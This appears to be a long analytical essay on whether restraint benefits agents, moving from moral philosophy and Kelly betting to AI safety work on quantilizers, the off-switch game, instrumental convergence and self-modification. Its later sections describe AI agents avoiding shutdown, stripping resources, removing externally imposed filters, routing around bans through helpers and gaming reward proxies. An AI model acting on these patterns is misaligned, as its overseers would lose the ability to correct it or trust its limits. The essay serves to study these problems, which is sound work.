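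In an example Parfit borrows from Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit wrote that taking the drug was rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. A disposition to keep promises might likewise be worth having even though some of the acts it produces are mistakes.

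Both philosophers allow that the restrained agent can do better overall, so their dispute matters less than it seems for whether restraint benefits the agent. It matters more for whether restraint lasts. An agent that regards each kept promise as a mistake has a standing reason to get rid of the disposition to keep promises once the other side has done its part, while an agent that agrees with Gauthier sees no mistake to correct.

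R. M. Hare and Peter Railton applied similar reasoning to utilitarianism and other forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by how much good they do. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare distinguished a critical level of thought, at which we ask which principles would do the most good if people followed them, from an intuitive level, at which we follow those principles without reopening the question. We need the intuitive level because in daily life we are short of time and information and tend to favour ourselves. The sophisticated consequentialist in Railton's 1984 paper on alienation need not calculate in most situations. He may act from love for his wife, provided he would change his ways if they stopped serving the general good. Railton gives the example of a tennis player who is so anxious to win that he plays badly, and who would win more often if he became absorbed in the game.

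In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), J. J. C. Smart objected to keeping a rule when we know that breaking it this time will do more good. If the rule's whole point is to do good, he argued, keeping it in such a case is superstition, a kind of rule worship. He still accepted using rules when there was no time to think or when his judgement was likely to be biased.

Hare's argument depends on how reliably an agent can tell when breaking a rule would be better. Suppose that it would be better in 20 cases out of 1,000, and that an agent notices 18 of them but also mistakes a tenth of the other 980 for exceptions. If it breaks the rule whenever that looks best, it will be right 18 times and wrong 98 times. If a good exception gains as much as a bad one loses, the agent would do far better never to break the rule. But if it mistakes only a hundredth of the 980 for exceptions, it will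 be right 18 times and wrong about 10 times, and will do better than if it always followed the rule. The argument therefore gets weaker as an agent's judgement improves. Hare accepted this, and held that an imaginary archangel who knows everything and favours nobody would not need everyday principles.

Rules can also help agents whose judgement is perfect. Sugden describes two footballers who must choose a direction at the same moment. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, 11% if both go right, and none if they choose differently. Each wants to do whatever the other will do, so calculation alone gives neither a decisive reason to go right. David Hodgson, whose 1967 book first discussed a game of this form, took it to show that a rule can achieve what separate calculation cannot. But the example gives Hobbes and Gauthier only limited support, because once each footballer expects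 the other to follow the rule, going right is also his own best move and requires no restraint.

### Moderation

The arguments so far concern what we owe to others. One tradition also praises people who want or take less for their own sake.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the temperate person from the merely self-controlled one. The self-controlled person resists strong desires for the wrong things, while the temperate person has no such desires and enjoys food, drink and sex in the right amount. Aristotle thought that taking too little pleasure in them was also a fault, but a rare one. By this standard Ulysses at the mast was neither temperate nor self-controlled, because he wanted to go to the Sirens and only the rope stopped him.

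In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, resisting the biscuits reduces the value of the dieter's cupboard from 5 to 3. A temperate person, who feels no temptation, would get the full 5 and gain nothing by keeping biscuits out of the house, so temperance makes binding oneself unnecessary. It is less clear whether temperance counts as restraint, because a person who doesn't want the biscuits isn't doing less than he could in pursuit of his goal.

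Aristotle recommended temperance partly because it is good for health, but also because he thought acting well is part of a good life, so the temperate person is already living well by choosing as he does. Hume's account of the same virtue is purely instrumental. He thought that we call drinking excessive only because it harms us, and that if strong liquor did no more damage than water, drinking unlimited amounts would not be wrong. He listed fasting, celibacy and self-denial for their own sake among the vices because they serve no purpose.

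Michael Slote went further than Aristotle in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). Simon's satisficer stops early to save effort, but Slote argued that it can be reasonable to take the lesser good even when the better one is freely available. He mentions fairy tales in which the hero is offered a wish and asks only that his family live comfortably. Few readers think the hero irrational for not asking for more.

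It is easy to suspect that such a hero has other reasons, such as a fear of what great wealth does to people. If so, he has chosen what is best for him after all. To test Slote's view, we have to remove every reason of that kind. Imagine two buttons, one of which makes the family comfortable while the other makes them comfortable and cures the daughter's bad back. Pressing the lesser button is then just a waste. The philosopher Ben Bradley made a related objection to satisficing as a theory of morality in 2006. If an outcome only has to be good enough, the theory can permit somebody to go out of his way to prevent a better one. Slote's claim is in any case not that moderation gets the agent more of what it wants, so it gives no support to the instrumental case. (Satisficers also face formal problems, which belong with the arguments that agents shed their limits.)

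Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), defended restraint in the use of power. He argued that modern technology has effths that reach further than anyone can predict, and that it takes large steps that may be impossible to undo, unlike evolution, which works by small steps and can survive its errors. He concluded that where the survival of humanity is at stake, we should give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of success.

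Part of the case for restraint is instrumental and quite conventional. Suppose that an irreversible project will bring 10 if it goes well and −100 if it goes badly, with a 10% chance of going badly. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If waiting would reveal the outcome, the agent could go ahead only when the project would go well, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus any loss from the delay. An agent that maximizes expected value would therefore hold back.

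Jonas would also hold back where a maximizer would not. If the chance of disaster were 5% and waiting taught us nothing, the project would have a positive expected value of 4.5. Jonas would still reject it because he thinks nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, however good the odds. This is a claim about duty, so calculating expected value can't refute it. The rule is hard to apply when abstaining could also lead to disaster, for example if a society gave up a risky technology that it later needed against a plague.

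### What argument can establish

Philosophical arguments can show which facts would make restraint pay, but they can't supply those facts. Gauthier's theory is the clearest example, because we can check it against the algebra. Sugden attributes three claims to him:

- In the world as it is, constraint is normally in each person's interest.
- The more constrained agents there are, the more each person gains by being one.
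- Everyone is better off if everyone is constrained.

With the payoffs above, an agent's gain from choosing constraint is [r(p − q) − q]/3. This rises with r whenever p is greater than q, so the claim about growing gains holds if people can tell honest partners from impostors better than chance. A wholly constrained population averages 1/3 + p/3 and a wholly straightforward one averages 1/3, so the claim about everyone holds if p is above zero. But whether constraint benefits an agent in practice depends on the actual values of p, q and r. Gauthier had no measurements of them, and Sugden describes what Gauthier offered instead as informal speculation.

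## When optimizing less achieves more in theory

Gauthier's constrained agents gain from restraint only because other people respond to it. An agent acting alone can also gain from restraint if optimizing fully risks ruin, or if its estimates or goal are wrong.

### Staking less than everything

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money, as often as he likes, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each dollar he stakes on heads returns $1.20 on average, so he maximizes his expected wealth by staking everything every time. After ten rounds, his expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times what he started with. But the first tails ruins him, so his chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That average comes entirely from the rare case where he wins all ten bets and has 1,024 times his starting wealth.

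Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, remarked that this average "would be little comfort" to a gambler who was probably broke. He considered a gambler who instead stakes a fixed fraction f of his wealth in each round. A win multiplies this gambler's wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If he wins with probability p, his wealth grows in the long run at a rate per round of

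G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is 20% for our coin. Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, calculates that the gambler's wealth then grows by about 2% a round. The same formula gives the growth for other stakes, here with a starting wealth of 1:

| Stake | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
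| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 | 2,200 |
| 100% | ruin | 0 | 83 million |

Over a series of favourable bets, a gambler who stakes half the best fraction of their money keeps about three quarters of the growth, while one who stakes twice the best fraction slowly loses money. A gambler who isn't sure of the odds is therefore safer staking too little than too much. If the coin really lands heads only 55% of the time, the best stake is 10%, and staking 20% produces practically no growth.

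Trained people make this mistake even when they know the odds. Lynn describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each and let them bet for half an hour on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Although the coin favoured them, 28% lost everything.

The argument for small stakes depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. Kelly imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should bet the whole dollar every time, because a loss this week does not reduce what he can stake next week.

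In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that most agents should not aim for the fastest long-run growth, and so should not stake Kelly's fraction, however long the game lasts. Maximizing growth is best for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same to it. An agent that values money linearly, so that its second million is worth as much as its first, cares only about its expected wealth and should still stake everything. Each round multiplies that expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, which is highest at f = 1. After 100 rounds the agent is almost certainly bankrupt, but its expected wealth is 83 million times what it started with, compared with 50 times under Kelly's fraction.

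Samuelson was right about this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's method as a practical tool but accepts that the objections are correct in theory. Kelly had written that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. He claimed only that in an endless game, a gambler who stakes the fraction Kelly's method recommends will eventually overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and then stay ahead.

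This can take a long time, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* points out for risky investments. With our coin, a gambler who stakes 20% needs about 1,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%.

Many investors who like Kelly's method stake less than it recommends. Ziemba reports a simulation where a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. The program ran it 1,000 times with Kelly's stakes and with half of them:

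| | Kelly's stakes | Half of Kelly's stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that ended ahead | 870 | 954 |
| Worst result | $18 | $145 |

Someone who dislikes volatility even more might not bet at all. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing average growth by its volatility, and by that measure the best stake on the 60% coin is zero.

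Staking 20% maximizes expected utility for an agent with logarithmic utility. Staking less helps the agent only if its calculation is wrong, for example because the coin really lands heads 55% of the time.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average, because the option with the highest estimate has usually been overestimated.

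Suppose an agent compares ten options that are all worth 0, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. With 100 options it will be about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

This alone does not make it a mistake to pick the option with the highest estimate. In this example the agent loses nothing, because the other nine options are no better. If the options differ and the agent has no reason to treat any of them differently, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice when all the errors are the same size. It will just turn out worse than the agent expected.

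The curse does harm when the agent compares uncertain options with one it knows well. Suppose it already has something certainly worth 1. The chance that at least one of the ten worthless options looks better than that is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. The agent then swaps 1 for 0, so it averages 0.18. If it had looked at only two of the options, it would have swapped 29% of the time and averaged 0.71. Additional options hurt here because the agent's beliefs don't meet the condition that the walker's did.

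Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates. The agent should combine each one with what it knew about such options beforehand:

corrected value = m + [s² / (s² + n²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value of options of this kind, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and n is the standard deviation of the errors. If m is 0 and true values vary as much as the errors do, an option estimated at 2 is worth 1 on average, so the agent should give up a certain value of 1 only for an option estimated at more than 2. In the example with ten worthless options, s is 0, so every corrected value is 0 and the agent stays where it is.

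An agent that makes this correction properly can examine as many options as it likes and choose the best. An agent that does not know how large its errors are can roughly approximate the correction by examining few options or requiring a large margin. These limits should become less useful as an agent gets better at judging its own reliability, though small misjudgements of that reliability do more harm when the search is wide.

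### When the measure comes apart from the goal

An agent can also estimate accurately and still fail because it is pursuing a proxy goal, a measure that stands in for what is really wanted. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways in which pursuing a proxy can go wrong. Suppose an agency wants to employ good translators:

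- Regressional: the agency hires whoever gets the top score in a test. That person is probably good, but was probably also lucky on the day.
- Extremal: among ordinary applicants, those who translate more pages a day know the language better. But somebody who delivers 200 pages a day isn't reading the text.
- Causal: good translators own many dictionaries, so the agency buys dictionaries for all its staff. Their translations do not improve, because owning dictionaries was an effect of being good at the job.
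- Adversarial: applicants find out what is in the test and memorize the answers.

Restraint doesn't help equally in all four cases. The regressional form is the optimizer's curse, and the agency should usually still hire the top scorer but expect less of that person than the score suggests. In the causal case, buying fewer dictionaries saves money but doesn't make anyone translate better. In the adversarial case, giving less weight to the test gives applicants less reason to cheat, though the agency also learns less from the honest ones. Restraint helps most with the extremal form. An agency that chose among applicants who deliver between 10 and 15 pages a day would get most of the benefit of the measure and avoid the people who aren't reading.

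Extremal failures are common in AI systems that learn from a score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of a system trained on a boat-racing game. The system got its highest score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never finished the race. A higher score normally means better racing, but this was no longer true at the scores the system could reach.

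### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as an answer to this problem. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people take when they do the same task. It keeps the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by its utility function, and picks one of those actions at random, with probability proportional to how common each is. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer that only considers actions people might take.

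Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of an AI system with the goal of curing cancer that might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. People who work on cancer hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer that starts from their actions probably wouldn't either.

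Taylor proved a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can do. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be a hidden cost of that action, which is zero or more and which the utility function leaves out. The quantilizer picks each action it keeps with probability D(a)/q, except that an action on the boundary may get less, and it never picks the others. So for every action, its probability Q(a) satisfies

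Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the trusted distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of imitating people, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. The proof works whichever actions are harmful, so the designer doesn't need to know which ones are.

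No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. An agent that used any action more than 1/q times as often as people do could break the guarantee, because all the hidden harm might come from that action. The highest-scoring agent within this limit uses the top-ranked actions 1/q times as often as people do and never uses the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

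Suppose people choose each of 1,000 actions equally often. The actions score from 1 to 1,000, and the top-scoring one does 10,000 points of harm that its score doesn't include.

| The agent picks from | Average score | Expected hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top action | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |
| The top 1% | 995.5 | 1,000 | −4.5 |
| The top 10% | 950.5 | 100 | 850.5 |
| The top 14% | 930.5 | 71 | 859 |
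| The top 50% | 750.5 | 20 | 730.5 |
| All actions | 500.5 | 10 | 490.5 |

If the agent picks from the top n actions, its net result is 1,000.5 − n/2 − 10,000/n. This is highest when n is about 141, or roughly the top 14% of actions. Picking from the top 10% is nearly as good, but picking from the top 1% reduces the net result to about zero, even though the agent then has only a one in ten chance of choosing the bad action.

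In practice nobody could calculate the best cutoff, because that requires knowing the size of the hidden cost. Someone who also knew where it was could pick the second-best action and get 999 points. If there were no hidden cost, picking from the top 10% instead of taking the top action would lose 49.5 points. Giving up those points to reduce the risk is worthwhile here if the chance that the top action has the hidden cost is above 0.5%.

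A maximizer would do better if the hidden harm were equally likely to be on any of the 1,000 actions. Its expected harm would be only 10, for a net result of 990, while a quantilizer using the top 10% would net 940.5. Quantilizing is therefore useful when very high scores are a warning sign. That is plausible for a system that searches through many actions, since an action that exploits an error in the score will tend to rank near the top.

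Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reached a similar result for an agent that moves between states, some of which display false rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If the displayed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of the states display false rewards, the best threshold is 0.9. A tenth of the states are above it, and at most a tenth of those display false rewards, so the agent's true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that went to the state with the highest displayed reward might stay permanently in one whose true reward was 0.

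A quantilizer does less well than a maximizer by its own utility function. In the worked case it scores 950.5 when it could have scored 1,000, and the person who avoids the hidden cost is whoever set the goal. The limit serves the agent too if the agent treats its utility function as imperfect evidence of what it is really after, but an agent that took the function as final would see the limit only as a loss. (Whether agents would keep such limits if they could rewrite themselves is a problem for satisficers as well.)

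### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem limits the quantilizer's risk only relative to that of its trusted distribution, so the guarantee is weak if that distribution is itself risky. If people doing a task cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% might cause one in every 100 attempts. For tasks that nobody has done before, there may be no suitable distribution. Even for familiar tasks, as Carey notes, the agent has to learn an approximation of the distribution from a sample of what people do, whereas the theorem applies to the exact distribution.

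The theorem also covers only hidden costs. Carey considers what happens when actions can have hidden benefits too. Imagine that half of the things people do have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. On average people do no hidden harm. But if the harmful half happen to have the higher scores, a quantilizer that picks from the top 50% does 1,000 of harm every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation comes with a guarantee. If the benefits can be unlimited but the harms can't, either imitation or plain maximizing gives a better guarantee than anything in between. (Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, with mixed results.)

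Another difficulty arises when an agent makes many choices in a row. If each choice does its own separate harm, the limit applies to each harm and to their sum. But some disasters take a series of unusual steps. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and people take each step one time in 100, so they cause the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at each step might take each step one time in ten, and so cause the disaster one time in 1,000, which is 1,000 times as often as people do. One that picks from the top 1% might cause it every time.

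The agent could instead rank whole plans and pick one from the top 10%, which would restore the limit of 10, but it could then hardly improve on people at any single step. If a plan has ten steps and the agent spreads its selectivity evenly, it can take an action at each step only about 1.26 times as often as people do, which amounts to picking from the top 79%. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* formalizes the idea for whole policies, treating the unknown cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. A designer must still decide how far the agent may depart from the trusted behaviour over the whole sequence of choices.

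### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores to lower ones. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents without this preference. The user gives such an agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and the agent has to make its expected results fall within that set. One example is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges in total for no more than €1 each, which gives the agent no reason to buy an eleventh.

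In the simplest case, the agent has a single measure, and its expected total should be 10. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each situation. Then it chooses an action freely, perhaps because it looks safe. If the agent could reach only expected totals between 4 and 8 after this action, it pairs the action with another one, after which it could reach between 12 and 20. It takes each action with a probability of one half and sets itself a target of 8 after the first and 12 after the second, so its expected total is still 10. In the next situation it does the same with its new target. Since each target is within reach, the agent fulfils the original aspiration however many steps there are, provided it was feasible to begin with.

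Many actions are compatible with an aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable or that stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. They also suggest avoiding situations in which the agent could make the world very unpredictable, whether by breaking down or on purpose. They advise against simply minimizing any of these measures, since that would again be optimizing too hard. Their agent instead chooses partly at random, favoring actions that look safer, because they consider a random action unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

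The guarantee holds only if the agent has a correct model of a finite environment where no situation ever recurs. It also covers only the average, so an agent can fulfill an aspiration of 10 by tossing a coin between a total of 0 and a total of 20. A user could ask for less variation, but an agent that is supposed to make its results certain has a reason to control whatever might disturb them. The method also has no equivalent of Taylor's limit on hidden costs. An agent that aims for the middle of the range of a bad measure will usually do less damage than one that pushes the measure as high as possible, but the theory doesn't quantify the difference.

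### Deferring to somebody who knows

An agent that is unsure of its goal can also let someone else decide whether it should act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, 2017) models this with a robot that wants what a human wants but isn't certain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

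Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is, she allows the act when it is good and prevents it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if U is the value of the act, deferring to a fully informed human is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of acting at once and switching off.

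The robot gains the same advantage as the walker who looked at the sky before deciding about the umbrella. It waits to act, and leaves its switch enabled, because it can learn something from the human's decision that it doesn't already know. It doesn't need a separate preference for obedience to behave this way.

Human beings make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

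0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 43%, so the robot should defer even to a rather unreliable human. But the result depends on how uncertain the robot is:

| Chance that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
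| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

The usual objection to the off-switch game is that the robot has reason to defer only while it is uncertain about what humans want. As it learns more about their wishes, it becomes more confident and should tolerate fewer human errors. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a human who never errs. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. One could reply that a robot that really knows what people want needs no supervision, which seems right if its confidence is justified.

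The argument also requires the robot's goal to depend on what the human wants. An agent with an unrelated goal would learn from the human's decision only what suited the human, so it would have no reason of this kind to leave the switch alone. It might still do so to avoid the consequences of being caught.

Unjustified confidence is a more practical worry. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 99% chance that the act is good, a better-informed judge would say 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. By the judge's estimate, acting is worth −2 and deferring 5.3.

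## Theoretical arguments that agents shed their limits

The overconfident robot in the off-switch game stops deferring because deferring lowers its expected score. Similarly, any agent that can remove a limit has a reason to do so if it expects to achieve more without it. Several theorists have argued that restraint usually isn't reflectively stable, meaning that an agent that could rewrite itself wouldn't keep it.

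### Why different goals lead to the same means

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to stay in operation, keep their current goals and gather resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain his reasoning with a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if somebody destroys it, gives it another goal or leaves it short of material, so it has a reason to prevent all of these. In 2012 Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means.

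Restraint looks like the opposite of these means, since it gives up options or leaves resources unused.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, and the right path leads to a choice among three others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the values of the four outcomes at random without favouring any of them. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right three times in four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would lie there 99% of the time. An agent that bound itself to the left path would usually give up the outcome it wanted most.

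Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021, for agents that collect rewards as they move through a finite set of states. Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of situations, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. In particular, most make it optimal to avoid being switched off, because shutdown reduces the many futures an agent could choose among to one.

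Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that an agent doesn't have to be a maximizer to tend toward the side with more outcomes. Suppose one outcome is on the left and three are on the right, their values are 10, 7, 5 and 0 in random order, and a satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 6. The left outcome is good enough half of the time, and the satisficer picks it in half of those cases. So it goes left one time in four and right three times in four, just as a maximizer would. Similar results hold for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.

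These arguments also hold for a quantilizer, but only if its trusted distribution makes every outcome equally likely. If the quantilizer starts from human behaviour instead, its cutoff limits how much more often it can go right than people do.

Even an agent that picks at random, or one that tries to get the worst outcome, goes right three times in four. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that the agent has any drive for power. Unlike a random agent, a maximizer would accept some loss to go right.

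The theorem requires the agent to be retargetable, meaning that for each goal that sends it left, we can rearrange the values into several goals that send it right. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that goes left whatever its goal is. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning methods to be more retargetable, though they call this speculation. They illustrate it with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects items from many rooms. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the rewards for items are, and an observer could mistake this inability for restraint. An algorithm that could explore the next three rooms could fetch a sword from one of them, and would leave whenever the sword was worth more than the key in the first room.

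The result also depends on what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If we assign random rewards to the moves, climbing down is best only one time in five, so most agents choose a move that kills them. If we instead assign the rewards to what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most agents climb down, because far more screens are possible if the player is alive. Agents therefore tend to preserve themselves when they care about later outcomes, but may not when they care only about their present action.

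### Taking what is useful

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled more directly how agents gather resources. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions and adds up the utility it gets from each. If the agent is indifferent to one region, can take resources from it without lasting loss, and could get more utility elsewhere with those resources than without them, then every optimal strategy involves taking something from that region.

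An agent that cares a little about a meadow will still strip it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. For example, it will do so if stripping the meadow gains it 8 units of utility elsewhere and the meadow's condition can never affect its utility by more than 5. An agent that cared more might not strip the meadow but still alter it. In the worked example, the agent rearranges the regions it cares about to suit its own values.

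Some writers had objected that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. In the model, this is true as long as the agent gains more by trading than by taking, so its restraint lasts only while the other side is strong enough to make force the worse option. Hobbes's Foole similarly argued that it is reasonable to break a covenant when doing so is to one's advantage.

### Satisficers that want to be maximizers

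The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that even a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, has a reason to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same situation, unless thinking uses up valuable resources or others penalize it for being a maximizer. Becoming one is therefore a promising way to reach the set level, and for an agent that can edit itself, it may be simpler than working out a detailed plan.

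One of Armstrong's readers gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer before a game begins. The satisficer wants an expected utility of at least 9, and the game starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it is offered 9, but it can get 10 by turning the 9 down. A satisficer that wins will take the 9 because 9 is enough, so its expected utility before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the 9 to get 10, so its expected utility is 9.

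Much like Strotz's consumer, whose later self abandons the plan, the satisficer has a later self that would settle too soon. It binds that self by rewriting itself. A satisficer with enough resolve to refuse the 9 wouldn't have to rewrite itself, but in this game it would then behave exactly like a maximizer.

The example works because the satisficer's target is just out of reach. A satisficer that wanted only 8.5 could stay as it was. Simon's original reason for satisficing still applies, because if a maximizer's extra thinking uses up more than 0.5, becoming a maximizer leaves the agent worse off.

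Armstrong later decided that the deeper problem is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. If pressing a button once would give the agent everything it requires, it could press the button and stop, turn itself into a maximizer that would press the button, or carry out some enormous unrelated project before pressing it. All of these are good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly note that building a powerful helper is a sure way to reach a set level. A designer who wants the agent to do little has to specify this separately, as Dima and colleagues do by giving their agents further criteria for choosing among acceptable actions.

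It also matters whether the level applies to expected utility or to the result itself. A one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so it satisfies an agent that wants an expected 9. If only the first nine paperclips count, the gamble is worth 0.009, and the agent will make nine instead. This is more sensible, but the agent is really a maximizer with a capped utility function. It still gains a little by raising its chance of having nine paperclips from 99% to 99.9%, and it might use a lot of resources to do so.

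### Bans and helpers

Designers could instead forbid the particular actions that worry them. Suppose an agent has four plans, worth 10, 9.8, 9.5 and 6 to it, and only the last is harmless. If the designers ban the first, the agent loses just 0.2 by switching to the second. That plan may do nearly as much harm, because whatever made the first plan score well probably makes similar plans score well. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. The ban works only if it covers all three harmful plans, and a more capable agent will find more plans that its designers didn't think of.

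People respond to rules in the same way. When Mexico City banned each car from the roads one day a week, some families bought a second car so they could drive every day.

Limits also tend to apply to the agent's own actions. If the agent gets someone else to act, or builds a system that acts for it, the limit may not apply to that person or system. For example, a monk who may not touch money can rely on a steward to handle it.

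Extending the limit to every harmful event, whoever causes it, would not ensure restraint. An agent that had to minimize the number of vases broken in a town, for example, would have a reason to control everyone who owned one. A better limit would cover whatever happens because of the agent, including through its helpers, but someone would then have to define what counts as happening because of the agent.

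These difficulties arise because the agent still wants what the limit forbids. An agent that wanted none of the harmful plans would not look for the next best one or want a helper to carry one out.

### Limits inside and outside the goal

When would an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goal? Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a chess-playing system that finds a bug through which it can change its own utility function. It could set the function to give full marks whatever happens on the board. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

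- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It makes the change, because afterwards everything will look perfect.
- An ignorant agent judges by its current function but doesn't realize that the change would affect how it plays. It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent judges by its current function and predicts its own later behaviour correctly. It sees that its altered self would stop trying to win, so it leaves the function alone.

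Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only modify itself in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. This confirms Omohundro's claim that agents tend to preserve their goals, provided they evaluate the future realistically.

The theorem has different consequences for a limit that is part of the agent's goal than for one added from outside. Suppose a delivery robot can carry 10 boxes a day if it avoids some vases, or 12 if it breaks two of them. The robot considers deleting whatever makes it careful.

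| | Stays careful | Stops being careful |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes delivered | 10 | 12 |
| Vases broken | 0 | 2 |
| Value if only boxes count | 10 | 12 |
| Value if each broken vase costs 5 | 10 | 2 |

If the robot's goal covers only boxes, and a separate filter keeps it away from the vases, it can achieve its goal better by removing the filter. If the goal also includes avoiding damage to the vases, the robot uses that goal to judge whether to drop its concern for them, and so keeps it. The drive to preserve goals therefore makes a limit stable when it is part of the goal and unstable when it is imposed from outside.

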